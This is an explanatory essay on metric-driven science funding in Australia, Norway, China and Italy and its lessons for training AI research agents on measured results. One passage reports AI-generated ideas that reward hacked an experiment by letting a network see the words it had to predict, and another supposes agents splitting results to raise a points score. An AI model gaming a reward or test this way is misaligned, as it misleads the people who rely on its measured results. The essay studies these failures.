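# Rewarding AI researchers by measured results: lessons from metric-driven science funding

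## Research paid by measured results: the background

Since the 1980s, governments have paid universities partly according to measured research output. They count publications or citations, or ask expert panels to grade finished work, and then give more money to the institutions that score well. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to do something similar with AI agents, which are language models that can write code, run experiments and act on the results. The developers score the results of an agent's research and use that score to train or select the agent. Both practices reward a proxy, which is a measurable substitute for something valued but hard to measure, as citations are for scientific worth. The funding systems have a track record of about forty years, but it concerns people and institutions, so how far it applies to trained models has to be judged case by case.

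### From block grants to performance funding

In post-war Europe, a state university was generally funded by a single block grant. As university systems grew, funders separated the money for teaching from the money for research, and many countries then made part of the research money depend on past performance. In *PRFS Design*, a report for the European Commission, Arnold (2017) found that governments had four motives for the change: to improve research, to correct particular faults in their national systems, to account to the public for the spending, and to gather information on which to base strategy. The mix of motives varied by country. The United Kingdom, which ran the first national research assessment in 1986, faced limited funds and rising research costs, and aimed to sustain excellent research in fewer places. Other governments hoped to strengthen their weaker institutions. In *Performance-based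 university research funding systems*, Hicks (2012) links the trend to "new public management", a movement to run public services through targets, competition and audit.

Performance-based research funding is a national system that funds universities according to an evaluation of research they have already done. Traag (2022), in *Citation models and research evaluation*, restates Hicks's four-part definition. The system must evaluate research, so reviews of teaching don't count. It must evaluate the research after it is done, which excludes grants awarded for a proposal. Funding must depend on the evaluation, so the Netherlands does not qualify, because it assesses university research nationally but does not use the results to allocate funds. Finally, the system must be national, which excludes bonus schemes within a single university. In the OECD's *Performance-based Funding for Public Research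 in Tertiary Education Institutions* (2010), Hicks counted thirteen countries with such a system.

The share of funding tied to results varied widely, from 25% of research support in the UK to 2% of block grants in Italy, according to a summary of Hicks's work from Georgia Tech, her university. Hicks concluded that the money mattered less than it seemed to, because universities competed mainly for the prestige of a good result. A small weight in a funding formula can therefore bring a large reward. Traag notes that universities also tend to apply the national criteria to departments and individuals, so a formula designed for institutions also affects individual careers.

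It is less clear whether the systems improved research. Arnold describes two reviews by the European Commission's research centre that found improvements in publication and citation measures in nearly all the EU countries studied, including countries that never adopted performance funding. The systems may have contributed, but the reviews could not isolate their net effect.

### Counts, citations and grades

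Governments chose three kinds of measures. The simplest is a count of publications. Some formulas, such as Norway's, pay more for papers in selected outlets, but Australia's early formula did not. A count is cheap and hard to dispute, but it measures little besides activity.

Citations, the references that later papers make to a piece of work, come closer to measuring influence. Traag objects that research quality is unobservable, so nobody can directly check how well citations track it. Citation counts also depend on factors unrelated to quality. Some fields cite more than others, older papers have had longer to collect citations, and a paper in a prominent journal attracts more of them partly because it appeared there. The journal impact factor, which is derived from citations, is roughly the average number of citations to a journal's papers from the preceding two years. Its inventors meant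 it to help librarians choose subscriptions.

In the third family, panels of experts read and grade a selection of work. Researchers tend to trust panels more than a formula, and panels can consider things that no database records. But they are expensive, which is why many governments preferred metrics. Expert grades are a proxy for merit too, since reviewers often disagree about the same paper.

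Many countries now combine the families, and dissatisfaction is widespread. In 2026 the OECD concluded that the overuse of publication counts, citation rates and impact factors had encouraged researchers to put quantity before quality. The Research on Research Institute's *Next-generation research assessment* lists six countries with national reforms under way, including the UK, Italy and Sweden.

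### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

This problem is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that any statistical regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that the regularity can be real and still depend on the institutions in place when the data were collected. A government that acts on the regularity changes those institutions.

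The better-known wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper about the auditing of British universities. The popular form of the law was therefore about academic assessment from the start. It is also more sweeping than Goodhart's original. The blog post *trying to do something you probably shouldn't* points out that Goodhart advised on New Zealand's 1989 central bank law, the beginning of modern inflation targeting. He is therefore very unlikely to have opposed targets in general.

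Campbell's law, from the American social scientist Donald Campbell, is probably older than Goodhart's; Wikipedia's *Goodhart's law* dates versions of it to 1969. It holds that the more people use a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it was supposed to monitor. The claim about distortion goes beyond Goodhart's law. A corrupted citation count is a nuisance to the funder who relies on it, but if scientists choose different research questions because of the count, this damages science in a way that a better statistic will not undo.

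### Four ways for a proxy to fail

In a Goodhart effect, the link between a proxy and what it stood for weakens once someone rewards the proxy. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms that can produce this effect. In their basic set-up, a regulator has a goal G but can see only a proxy M, and accepts every case where M reaches some threshold.

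The **regressional** form arises when the proxy is the goal plus random noise, M = G + noise. Cases with a very high M tend to have both a high G and lucky noise, so their true value is predictably lower than their score. If merit and noise follow bell curves of equal width, a paper that scores four points above average is expected to be only two points better than average. Traag explains that small scientific journals have more extreme citation averages than large ones, partly because an average over fewer papers varies more. A funder who picks the journals with the highest averages will therefore pick some small ones that were merely lucky. The standard correction is to pull each estimate towards the typical value, more strongly where there is less data. Because this correction exists, *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of decision-making agents, calls the regressional form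 seemingly the easiest to beat. The correction removes the predictable error but cannot recover merit that the proxy failed to capture, and Manheim and Garrabrant regard some loss as unavoidable with any inexact measure.

An **extremal** failure occurs when a relationship that holds over the ordinary range breaks down outside it. Among scientists who publish a few papers a year, those who publish more may well contribute more. But the easiest way to reach forty is to split results and cut checking, so the earlier relationship is no guide to papers produced that way. The OECD describes the quantity-over-quality pattern one would expect. This failure is hard to anticipate because the data that would reveal it do not exist until someone has pushed the proxy beyond its ordinary range.

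**Causal.** A proxy can correlate with the goal without causing it. Papers with several authors attract more citations than papers with one, and Traag suggests this may be because the most interesting questions draw larger teams. If so, a funder who pays for collaboration will get longer author lists but no better science, because adding authors doesn't make a question more interesting.

In the **adversarial** case, other people respond to the measure in pursuit of their own goals. Scientists who know that citations count can cite themselves or agree to cite one another. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to the possibly apocryphal story of colonial officials in India who paid for dead cobras, which gave people a reason to breed them.

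These mechanisms often occur together, but they call for different remedies. Regressional and extremal effects can arise from selection alone, even if nobody changes their behavior, so policing misconduct will not remove them. An adversarial effect gets worse as people learn the rules, so a statistical correction that worked last year may fail this year.

### The task that nobody measures

Another problem arises even when the measure is perfect. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed an employer who needs a worker to do two tasks but can measure only one. The more effort the worker puts into one task, the harder it is to put effort into the other, so a larger bonus for the measured task draws effort away from the unmeasured one. The improvement in measured results is real, but the employer can't measure the loss on the other task. When the unmeasured task matters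 enough, the employer does best to weaken the bonus, and in some cases to pay a flat wage.

Teaching is an obvious example of university work that research metrics don't measure. Arnold reported concern in Sweden that performance funding for research led universities to neglect education, and the UK proposed a separate framework for teaching excellence to counterbalance its research assessment. In an article from the European Commission, he extended the warning to knowledge exchange with the rest of society. These are worries and policy responses rather than measurements of lost teaching quality, as one would expect when nobody measured the neglected task. The same logic applies within a single research project, where a reward for the headline result pays nothing for checking the code or writing up the failed runs.

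### Training an AI agent on research results

Imitation is one of two broad ways to teach a language model to do research. Developers collect records of how capable researchers worked and adjust the model's weights, which are its internal numbers, to make it more likely to produce similar text. These records can include human researchers' choices, as the title of *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories* (2026) indicates. Because this training rewards resemblance to the records, the model picks up both good and bad habits from them and is not directly rewarded for finding methods they lack.

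An outcome-rewarded AI researcher is an AI agent that developers train or select by scoring the results of its research, rather than by having it imitate how experts work. Developers usually train it with reinforcement learning, in which they score a model's outputs and adjust the model to produce more of what scored well. The score may come from an experiment or from an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's work. Some developers train these judges on citations.

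*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains a language model to propose research ideas by rewarding it for measured results. The researchers gave an open-weight model, Qwen3-30B, the code for an AI training problem and asked for ideas to improve it. In one problem, the goal was to make a small model better at mathematics within a fixed training time. Qwen3-30B produced 256 ideas at a time. A second language model turned each idea into code, a computer cluster ran the experiments, and the resulting accuracy on test problems became the reward. An idea whose code failed to run earned zero. The training algorithm then compared each idea's reward with the average of its group and adjusted Qwen3-30B's weights to make above-average ideas more likely and below-average ones less likely. The system used only this reward to judge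 ideas, with no separate standard for good research.

The average reward on the mathematics problem rose from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 rounds. But the best idea's reward in each round showed no clear upward trend, and the researchers cared more about one breakthrough than about many safe ideas. On their other problem, training a small language model quickly, versions of the same two simple modifications made up 51 of the 128 ideas in the first round and 119 of 128 by the end.

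The way the reward was calculated explains much of this. On the mathematics problem, the original code already scored 0.480, far above the group average, which was low because so many ideas crashed and earned zero. An idea that changed almost nothing could therefore earn an above-average reward. Si and colleagues also found that ideas with longer reasoning behind them ran successfully less often, and that the model's reasoning became shorter as training went on. None of this involved cheating. The researchers wanted discoveries, but the reward they had set favoured ideas that ran reliably.

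The team also encountered the other kind of failure, reward hacking, which means earning the reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. Gaming is the more general word, for people and AI agents alike, for raising a measured score without the merit it stands for. While the team was developing the language-model problem, several ideas changed the network so that it could see the words it was supposed to predict, which produces an excellent score and a useless model. The team fixed the evaluation settings and rewrote the test so that the network had to predict one word at a time. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), an earlier study of models trained against a proxy, had set adversarial Goodhart aside because its models were too weak to manipulate the measure. It cautioned that stronger models might do so, and its results are a poor guide to what current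 agents will do.

The same score can also be used to select ideas without training the model. Si and colleagues also ran an evolutionary search, in which they left the weights unchanged, showed the model its most successful earlier ideas and asked for variants, along with some entirely new ideas. Within ten rounds the search reached 69.4% on the mathematics problem, slightly above the 68.8% achieved by the best student in a Stanford course that had set the same task. The search used stronger models than the training run did, so this is not a clean comparison of the two methods. Still, the methods reward different things even when they use the same score, because the search keeps the best result while training raises the average.

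Developers can also combine imitation with outcome rewards. In *Scientist World* (2026), researchers trained a small model to propose ideas, which a separate system carried out. The model first learned from 1,000 examples of recorded research attempts, which the researchers had cleaned of fabricated results so that the model would not learn to fabricate them. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on 1,500 ideas with measured outcomes. The trained model's median idea matched the paper's reference level for frontier systems on a held-out check, which uses data or criteria that the agent cannot see or influence.

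Anyone who rewards researchers by measured results has to decide what to score, how to notice when the score stops reflecting the goal, and what to change when that happens. Research funders have had to answer the same questions, and many began with the easiest number to collect, the count of papers.

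## Choosing the measure: counting publications

Australia and Norway tied university funding to publication counts. Australia started in the 1990s and paid the same for an article in any journal that had other researchers review papers before accepting them. Norway followed a decade later. The designers of its formula knew of reports that Australia's had encouraged weak papers, so they paid more for articles in leading journals. Universities in China paid cash directly to authors. Researchers published more in all three countries. It is harder to establish whether the research got worse, and specialists were still arguing about Australia in 2017.

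### Australia pays by the paper

The Australian government funded university research projects through its research councils, which awarded grants after peer review. It also gave each university a block grant and earmarked about 5% of it for research and research training. From the early 1990s it used a formula to divide the earmarked money among universities. According to *What Happens When Funding Is Linked to Publication Counts?* (Butler, 2004), the formula at first rewarded only the money a university had earned from outside sources, and in 1995 the government added publications and postgraduate degrees. In 1996 the largest scheme distributed A$218.6 million, with 82.5% based on research income, 12.5% on publications and 5% on completed higher degrees.

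Universities soon worked out how much each publication earned by dividing the money tied to publications by the number of publications. The figure was A$761 in 1996. By 2002, when the government had moved much more of its research budget into formulas, it had reached A$3,307. A book earned five times as much as an article. Funding did not depend on where an article appeared, so a breakthrough in *Nature* earned the same as a routine paper in an obscure journal.

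Linda Butler, who analysed publication data at the Australian National University, studied how universities responded. She sorted the journals in the Science Citation Index, a commercial database, into quartiles by the average number of citations their papers received, then tracked Australian universities' share of the world's papers in each quartile. Her submission to a government review, *Higher Education at the Crossroads* (Butler, 2002), compared 1990–94 with 1996–2000. The universities' share rose by 24% in the top quartile, 19% in the second, 43% in the third and 67% in the bottom. These are relative increases in small shares. The bottom-quartile share, for example, rose from about 0.8% to 1.3%.

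Her 2004 chapter used a slightly earlier starting point and added a comparison with the 1980s, when universities had no such incentive:

| Change in Australian universities' share of world papers | Top quartile | Second | Third | Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1981–85 to 1988–92 | −2% | −8% | +22% | −4% |
| 1989–93 to 1996–2000 | +28% | +15% | +55% | +100% |

Growth of this kind can lower the average without reducing the amount of good work. Suppose a university starts with 100 papers in each quartile of journals and grows at the rates in Butler's 2002 submission. It ends with 124, 119, 143 and 167, from the top quartile to the bottom. It now publishes 43 more papers in the better half of journals, but their share of its output has fallen from 50% to 44%. For this reason, some Australians who saw the data called it good news. Butler replied that the government had meant to reward quality,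 which a publication count doesn't measure.

She also checked other explanations for the increase. A reform in 1988 had turned many colleges into universities, but these new institutions accounted for less than a third of the extra output. Staff numbers had grown, but no faster than before. The most persuasive check was a comparison with research organisations that the formula did not cover. Hospitals, government agencies and CSIRO, the national research organisation, showed no turning point in the early 1990s, and CSIRO's share of world papers declined. If a general change in Australian science or in the database had caused the jump, the jump should have appeared in these organisations too.

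A university had to prove that a journal was refereed unless the journal appeared in the commercial index, so indexed journals became the convenient choice. Some of the growth Butler measured may therefore be papers that researchers would otherwise have published in places the index did not cover, though that shift would also have been a response to the formula.

Butler's other comparison, between two universities she called X and Y, is weaker. Both had large medical schools and similar research interests, and both set out in the late 1980s to raise their research profile. X began to distribute much of its research money by a formula that relied heavily on publication counts. Y chose particular disciplines, gave them more resources and recruited promising young researchers. Y also used publication counts, but X allocated four times as large a share of its funds that way. Butler measured the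 citation impact of the journals in which each university published. At X, it fell faster and for longer than the average for Australian universities, and later partly recovered. At Y, it was below 0.8 of the world average throughout the 1980s and improved markedly in the 1990s.

X's decline began in 1985, before it adopted the formula. Y also more than doubled its research-only staff between 1988 and 2000, while X's grew by 46%. The comparison suggests that hiring good people in chosen fields was a sound strategy, but it can't separate the effect of counting papers from that of the hiring.

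### The dispute over what the formula did

The standard warning against paying for publications is Butler's 2003 paper, *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications*. It reported that Australia's share of the papers in the ISI index had grown by 25% in a decade. Over roughly the same period, the country's citation impact fell from sixth among 11 developed countries in 1988 to tenth by 1993. Butler attributed this pattern to a growing culture of evaluation, in which funding followed publication counts both between universities and within them.

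In *Perverse effects of output-based research funding?*, van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandstrom (2017) repeated the analysis with longer time series and rejected Butler's main conclusion. In their data, Australia's share of world output and the quality of its research both rose after it introduced performance funding. They also had difficulty finding the decline when they reconstructed her data. They concluded that if funding by output affects quality at all, the effect is positive.

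Much of the disagreement is about timing, and Purnell (2019) summarises it in *The effect of the Indonesian higher education evaluation system on conference proceedings*. Critics argued that Butler had looked too early for the policy to have had an effect. She answered that universities knew the policy was coming and changed their behaviour well before it took effect. University X offers some support for her answer, since it had its own counting formula by the late 1980s. But universities did not report publications to the government until 1993, and the national formula did not include them until 1995, by which time Australia had already fallen to tenth place. Anticipation would have to explain nearly all of that fall, and X's decline started before its internal formula existed.

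The two sides also measured different things. Butler's quartiles describe journals, and a paper in a little-cited journal can still be good. Her critics had citation data for individual articles. Butler replied that she had never equated low-impact journals with low-quality papers, and repeated that Australian researchers had also increased their output in high-impact journals, though more slowly. A later study of regions, *Quantity versus quality in publication activity* (2023), suggests how both accounts could be accurate. In regions where researchers published more, average field-adjusted citations were higher, but a smaller share of the papers appeared in top-quartile journals.

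Butler's best-supported finding is that universities published more under the formula, with the greatest growth in the least-cited journals, while comparable organisations outside the formula did not follow the same pattern. Her claim that the formula lowered the impact of Australian research has not held up, because the decline came too early for the formula to have caused it and the longer series does not show it continuing. The opposite claim, that the formula improved quality, is no better supported. Citation impact rose after the policy, but nobody knows how it would have changed otherwise, and the 2017 conclusion was phrased conditionally.

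The publication count also proved hard to remove. In 1999 the government proposed dropping it, arguing that it had probably increased the volume of publications at the expense of quality. By then more than half of the universities, especially the smaller ones, received more than the nominal 10% of their main research allocation through publications, and one received over 40%. The committee representing the universities argued for keeping the count, and the government withdrew its proposal. Central Queensland University later complained that collecting and verifying its publications cost more than the publications earned.

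### Norway adds a second level

Norway's government wanted more research, and especially more international publishing. Schneider writes in *Publications or Citations* that the designers of Norway's Publication Indicator were well aware of the Australian results. They divided journals and book publishers into two levels. Level 1 includes any outlet that meets basic scholarly standards such as external peer review. Level 2 is for the leading outlets in each field, which together may account for no more than about a fifth of the field's publications. Committees of academics choose the Level 2 outlets.

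An article in a level-1 journal earns one point and an article in a level-2 journal earns three. Co-authors share the points equally, so a level-1 article with four authors earns each of them 0.25. Each university adds up its authors' points, and the government divides a fixed sum among the universities in proportion to their totals. If every university doubles its points, each point is worth half as much and each university's funding stays the same.

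Dividing each paper's credit among its authors removes the easy option of raising the count by adding names. Italy's national assessment of research from 2004 to 2010 instead gave a paper full credit however many authors it had. It asked universities to submit three works per professor and deducted half a point for each missing work, so a productive professor could help the university by adding an unproductive colleague's name to a spare paper. In *When research assessment exercises leave room for opportunistic behavior*, Abramo, D'Angelo and Di Costa (2018) looked at science professors who published nothing during the assessment period and then began to publish after the rules became known. At several universities, an unusually high share of these professors' papers had only co-authors from the same university. This pattern would be expected if colleagues were giving away authorship, although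 some of them may have been giving real help.

Dividing the points among authors does nothing to discourage "salami slicing", the practice of splitting one piece of research into several thin papers. Suppose a team of four has enough material for one strong article in a level-2 journal, which would earn 3 points, or 0.75 each. If the team splits it into four level-1 articles, it earns 4 points, or 1 each, which is a third more. Because of the extra weight for level 2, the team has to produce more than three slices to gain, but this only protects work that could reach level 2. An ordinary study that would appear at level 1 anyway earns twice as much when split in two. A higher weight for level 2 would protect the best work from finer slicing, but it would also raise the stakes in deciding which journals belong there.

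In theory, then, Norwegian researchers had a reason to slice their work into more papers. *Evaluation of the Norwegian Publication Indicator* (Aagaard, Bloch and colleagues, 2014), which the Norwegian universities' association commissioned from Aarhus University in Denmark, found no evidence that they did. Total points rose by 82% between 2004 and 2012. The number of Norwegian papers in Web of Science, an international database, rose by 69%, so better record-keeping in Norway cannot account for the whole increase in points. Citation impact stayed roughly flat, at a fairly low level by international standards. The evaluation also found no harm to national or international collaboration.

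Some of the growth would have happened anyway. The rise in Web of Science papers began before the indicator, and Norway increased its research spending sharply over the same years. The evaluators judged that the indicator had probably contributed to the volume of research but had not improved its quality, at least as measured by citations. This did not surprise them, because they saw the two levels mainly as a way to prevent harm.

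Where the growth came from helps to explain why slicing didn't appear. The number of researchers who published anything almost tripled, while research staff grew by only about 21%. Among those who published, the average number of level-1 publications rose by 20% and of level-2 publications by 10%. Most of the extra papers therefore seem to have come from people who had previously published little or nothing, and who could raise their score by writing up work they had neglected. The evaluators saw the largest effects where publishing had not been a priority. But they were looking at national trends, and accepted that individual cases of undesirable behaviour certainly existed.

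Researchers probably also had reasons outside the formula not to split their results. Four papers take more work to write and get through review than one, and a strong article usually helps a job or grant application more than several thin ones. These reasons may not restrain an AI agent rewarded under a similar points scheme, because it can split a result with very little effort and has no career to protect. Unless the score penalises thin papers, training would favour splitting results as soon as the agent discovered the strategy.

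Schneider, Aagaard and Bloch (2016), in *What happens when national research funding is linked to differentiated publication counts?*, compared Norway with Australia. Norwegian output rose without any shift towards the lowest-impact journals, and they concluded that a formula with different weights had led to a different outcome. Traag reads the comparison the same way. But *Counterintuitive effects of incentives?* (2017), a reply in the same journal, argues that their evidence contradicts their conclusion. The two countries also differed in more than their weights. Norwegian budgets were growing, while Butler described Australian university funds in the 1990s as extremely tight, and researchers who are short of money may well take the quickest way to get more. If the 2017 critics are right that Australian impact rose, Norway's flat citation record isn't obviously better. The Norwegian case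 does show that a country can pay for publications for years without a visible fall in quality, but the evidence that the second level was the reason is weaker.

Another problem was that Norway used one scale for every field, and the average professor in the humanities earned about two and a half times as many points as the average professor in medicine. The evaluators thought this was mainly because the indicator divided each paper's points among its authors, and medical papers tend to have many. Denmark adopted the Norwegian model but made universities compete for money only within broad areas such as the humanities or the health sciences, which reduces this problem. Many Norwegian researchers also thought the process for choosing level-2 journals was opaque and open to special interests.

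In September 2024 the Norwegian government's register of publication channels announced that publication points would no longer count towards university funding from 2025. Kanalregisteret's *Academic publishing is no longer part of the funding of higher education* (2024) explains that the 2025 allocation would have used publications from 2023, so those points earn universities nothing. Universities must still report their publications, and research institutes and the health sector will still receive money for points. The notice gives no reason for the decision. A decade earlier, the evaluators had observed that a shortage of publications was no longer Norway's main problem and that the country might want to reconsider what it rewarded.

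### How a national formula reaches individuals

Norway's indicator determined the distribution of only about 2% of total funding for universities and colleges. Its designers said it was unsuitable for judging individual researchers, because good work sometimes appears in minor journals and weak work in prestigious ones. The resulting scoring errors partly cancel out across thousands of papers, but they may not for someone with two papers in a year, whose score can be badly misleading.

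Many universities used the indicator on individuals anyway. The evaluators surveyed researchers and managers and studied four institutions in detail. They found that the financial incentive generally weakened as it passed down from the ministry to the department. But researchers were often under strong pressure, because managers monitored individual points, set targets for each person and published comparisons. The indicator's much-praised simplicity made this easy, and once every article had a public score, departments that wanted to ignore the scores had trouble doing so. The evaluators suspected damage to job satisfaction and to researchers' sense that their work was meaningful, which publication statistics would not reveal. They also found that output kept growing while the monetary value of a point fell considerably, which is hard to explain if money was the main motive.

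The same thing had happened earlier in Australia. Butler complained in 2002 that many universities used the national formula to pass money on to the faculties, departments and even researchers who had "earned" it. Later research on Australian universities, quoted by Abramo and colleagues, found that they overwhelmingly copied the main national indicators for internal use and changed only minor details. In Norway, local practice also often followed national incentives closely, but this varied a great deal between institutions, fields and departments.

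Hicks found that universities compete mainly for prestige, and something similar seems to be true of individual researchers. The consultancy Technopolis Group suggests that researchers care more about esteem and career prospects than about how much their institution receives, and each layer of management may make a measure matter more. Norway's decision to stop paying for points will test this. If the pressure came mainly from targets and comparisons, it may continue as long as universities keep collecting the numbers.

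Unlike a university researcher, an outcome-rewarded AI researcher has no department between it and the score, so there are no managers to exaggerate a small incentive or soften a bad one. Some Australian universities passed on the national formula, while others pursued their own strategies. In Butler's data, fifteen universities had their fastest growth in the bottom quartile of journals, but James Cook University had its fastest growth in the top quartile. A training reward acts on the model directly, without this local variation.

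### Cash for each paper

Chinese universities paid authors directly for publishing papers. *Publish or impoverish* (Quan, Chen and Shu, 2017) collected 168 policy documents from 100 universities, covering 1999 to 2016. Rewards for a paper in a journal indexed by Web of Science ranged from $30 to $165,000, and the average had risen for a decade. No single national rule required these payments. According to the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, institutions also set high publication quotas and made papers a main criterion for promotion and funding.

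Some evidence suggests that the money affected who was listed as an author. *PreprintMatch* (2022) used a tool to match preprints, papers posted online before peer review, with their later journal versions. Researchers in China added more authors between preprint and publication than researchers in countries with similar output. Universities paid for journal articles but not for preprints, so a financial reward for authorship is one possible explanation. Papers can also gain authors for legitimate reasons, such as when reviewers ask for more experiments.

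In February 2020 China's science and education ministries told institutions to stop paying bonuses for journal papers. They also banned hiring or promoting researchers solely on their number of papers or citations, as reported in Nature Index's *China bans cash rewards for publishing papers* (2020). Under the new rules, papers would remain a main criterion only for basic research, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *New Chinese Policy Could Reshape Global STM Publishing* (2020).

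Little is known about the effect of the ban. *PreprintMatch* found no change in authorship by 2022, though that was early to expect one. *The Securitization of Science* (2026) reports that China's annual publications in the Scopus database rose from about 604,000 in 2018 to 1.31 million in 2025. Over the same period, the citation impact of papers written entirely within China rose from 0.85 of the world average to about 1.01, after adjustment for field and year. Neither trend shows whether the ban worked, because China's research capacity was expanding throughout and the national totals combine universities that stopped paying with any that carried on under another name.

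South Africa's government pays universities a subsidy for each publication in an outlet on its approved lists, and some universities have passed part of the money on to the researchers. The subsidy attracted predatory journals, which charge authors a fee and do little or no real reviewing. If such a journal got onto an approved list, its papers earned the same subsidy as those in a sound journal.

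Other countries that rely on lists have had the same difficulty. In Ukraine, applicants for degrees and grants list their papers in journals indexed by Scopus or Web of Science. Scopus sometimes removes a journal over doubts about its standards, but by then the authors have already received their rewards. *Analysis of publications by authors of Ukrainian institutes in Scopus-delisted titles* (2022) warns that these papers may continue to influence funding, because the Ukrainian system had no procedure for dealing with them. Indonesia's promotion guidelines from 2012 to 2017 did not distinguish conference papers from journal articles. Purnell found that the proportion of conference papers in Indonesian output then rose far above the world norm, unlike in any other South East Asian country. Indonesia also hosted a growing share of the conferences. He considers the promotion rules the most likely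 cause, since conference papers are usually quicker and easier to publish.

In each case researchers appear to have looked for the easiest publication that earned full credit. A list of approved outlets keeps out weak work only as well as its least selective outlet does, and the funder has to keep checking the list after researchers have learned which outlet that is.

The best comparison of cash with other rewards comes from submissions to the journal *Science*. *Changing Incentives to Publish* (Franzoni, Scellato and Stephan, 2011) uses records of 110,870 articles submitted between 2000 and 2009, of which the journal accepted 7.3%. It focuses on 30 countries, 11 of which introduced a new incentive to publish during the decade. China, South Korea and Turkey paid cash bonuses, which came to about 7.5% of salary in Turkey and could reach half of a salary or more in China. Six other countries,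 including Australia, Norway and Italy, tied institutions' funding to publications. Germany and Spain tied salary or promotion to them.

The researchers estimated how submissions changed within each country after its policy began, controlling for worldwide trends and spending on university research. Cash bonuses were associated with a 46% increase in submissions, institutional funding with 24% and career rewards with 12%. Only career rewards were associated with a statistically significant change in the number of papers published in *Science*, an increase of 34%. In the main analysis, cash bonuses were associated with a lower acceptance rate.

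An author who might win a large bonus loses little by sending *Science* a paper it will probably reject, but the journal's editors and reviewers have to spend time on it. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Are Cash Bonuses the Right Incentive for Science Authors* (2011) adds that each rejected paper then goes to another journal, where more reviewers must read it. A promotion committee, by contrast, usually considers a researcher's whole record, so repeatedly submitting papers that are unlikely to be accepted gains the researcher nothing.

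The results are less firm than the percentages suggest. Only three countries introduced cash bonuses, and the estimate of their effect on acceptances is compatible with anything from a fall of over 40% to a rise of over 70%, so it does not prove that cash has no effect. The drop in the acceptance rate also lost statistical significance when the researchers allowed for international collaboration and for the nationality of the journal's editors. Franzoni and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one journal and could not test for causation, and that countries may have made other reforms at the same time. The finding that incentives increase submissions is firmer, since it held in every check they made.

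Abramo and colleagues think the Australian government could easily have avoided the problem by paying for the total impact of a university's papers instead of their number, which would have left universities no reason to produce papers of little value. Schneider tested such a change for Denmark, where the Technical University of Denmark had complained that the Norwegian model rewarded quantity. Using Danish science and technology papers from 2009, he found that a citation-based formula would benefit high-performing universities more, although the Technical University already gained the most from the existing one. He also argued that universities would find citations harder to influence than publication counts.

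## Choosing the measure: counting citations

Researchers can write as many papers as they have time for, but most of their citations have to come from other people. This is the main reason to expect, as Schneider did, that citations would be harder to influence than publication counts. In 2012 Italy made citations part of the requirements for becoming a professor, which tested this idea on a large scale. Italian professors then cited their own work about a tenth more, by the most careful estimate. Specialists disagree about how widespread the change was and how much of it was gaming.

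### Why citations looked safer

In the sociologist Robert Merton's traditional account, scientists cite a paper to acknowledge that they used it. On this view, a citation count shows how many researchers found the paper useful. Many of them have never met its author and gain nothing by citing it, so their combined judgement should be hard to corrupt.

Other sociologists objected that scientists also cite for rhetorical and political reasons. Abramo, D'Angelo and Grilli (2021), in *The effects of citation-based research evaluation schemes on self-citation behavior*, quote a 2008 review that concluded that non-scientific motives play a part but are not strong enough to stop citations from being a reliable measure of impact. The review predates the Italian reform, and rewarding citations could change the citing habits it described.

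### The h-index and its arithmetic

A researcher's total citations can depend almost entirely on one famous paper. In 2005 the physicist Jorge Hirsch proposed an alternative, the h-index, which is the largest number h for which h of the researcher's papers have at least h citations each. *Comparison of researchers' impact indices* says the h-index is popular because it is easy to compute and combines quantity and quality in one number.

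To find someone's h-index, list their papers from most to least cited and look for the last paper whose citations are at least equal to its position in the list. Here is an invented researcher with seven papers:

| Position in the list | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations at first | 25 | 12 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| After two self-citations | 25 | 12 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 |

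At first, h is 5 because the fifth paper has five citations and the sixth also has five, one short of the six needed to raise h. The researcher then publishes a new paper that cites both. Each now has six citations, and h rises to 6. Those two references increased the researcher's total citations by 3%, from 65 to 67, but the h-index by 20%. If both had gone to the most-cited paper, h would not have changed. Reaching 7 would take six more self-citations, spread over at least three new papers.

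An author can look up which of their papers sit just below the threshold and cite those, while other scientists have no reason to favour them. *The practice of self-citations* (Peroni, Ciancarini and colleagues, 2019) mentions a 2011 simulation of this strategy. It is hard to detect in practice because two extra references are easy to miss in a long list. Authors also have good reasons to cite themselves, such as building on an earlier result or avoiding an accusation of publishing it twice.

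Self-citations may also attract citations from other people. A study of Norwegian scientists, which Abramo and colleagues describe, estimated that each self-citation brings roughly one additional outside citation after a year and roughly three after five years. Some of this could be because productive scientists both cite themselves more and are cited more by others. If the effect is real, a funder who excludes self-citations will still reward some of the outside citations they attract.

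### Italy ties promotion to citations

Italian universities had a long-standing problem with favouritism in academic appointments, and earlier governments had changed the competition rules several times with modest success. Law 240 of 2010 instead created a national qualification that researchers must obtain before they can apply to become associate or full professors. A new agency, ANVUR, calculated the measures candidates had to meet. It also ran a separate assessment of universities, which used citation data alongside expert panels.

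For the sciences, ANVUR used the number of journal articles, the number of citations and the h-index as indicators, adjusted for the length of a candidate's career. The initial thresholds were the medians for professors already at the rank sought, so a candidate for full professor had to outscore half of the existing full professors on two of the three indicators. Only the article count did not depend on citations, so any candidate who met this rule had passed at least one citation threshold. A committee of five professors, who had to pass thresholds of their own, then made the final decision. In most of the humanities and social sciences, the indicators did not use citations.

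The 2012 round drew 59,148 applications. Unlike Norway's formula, the Italian thresholds applied to individuals from the start, and researchers had to meet them to be promoted. Self-citations counted in full.

### The inwardness study

Author self-citations are fairly easy to count, but they miss another strategy. In a citation club, researchers agree to cite one another's papers, and if they have never written together, none of these references will appear as a self-citation. Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich (2019), in *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation*, looked for both strategies at once by treating the whole country as the author. They defined inwardness as the share of a country's citations that come from papers by authors in the same country:

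inwardness = (citations from the same country ÷ all citations received) × 100

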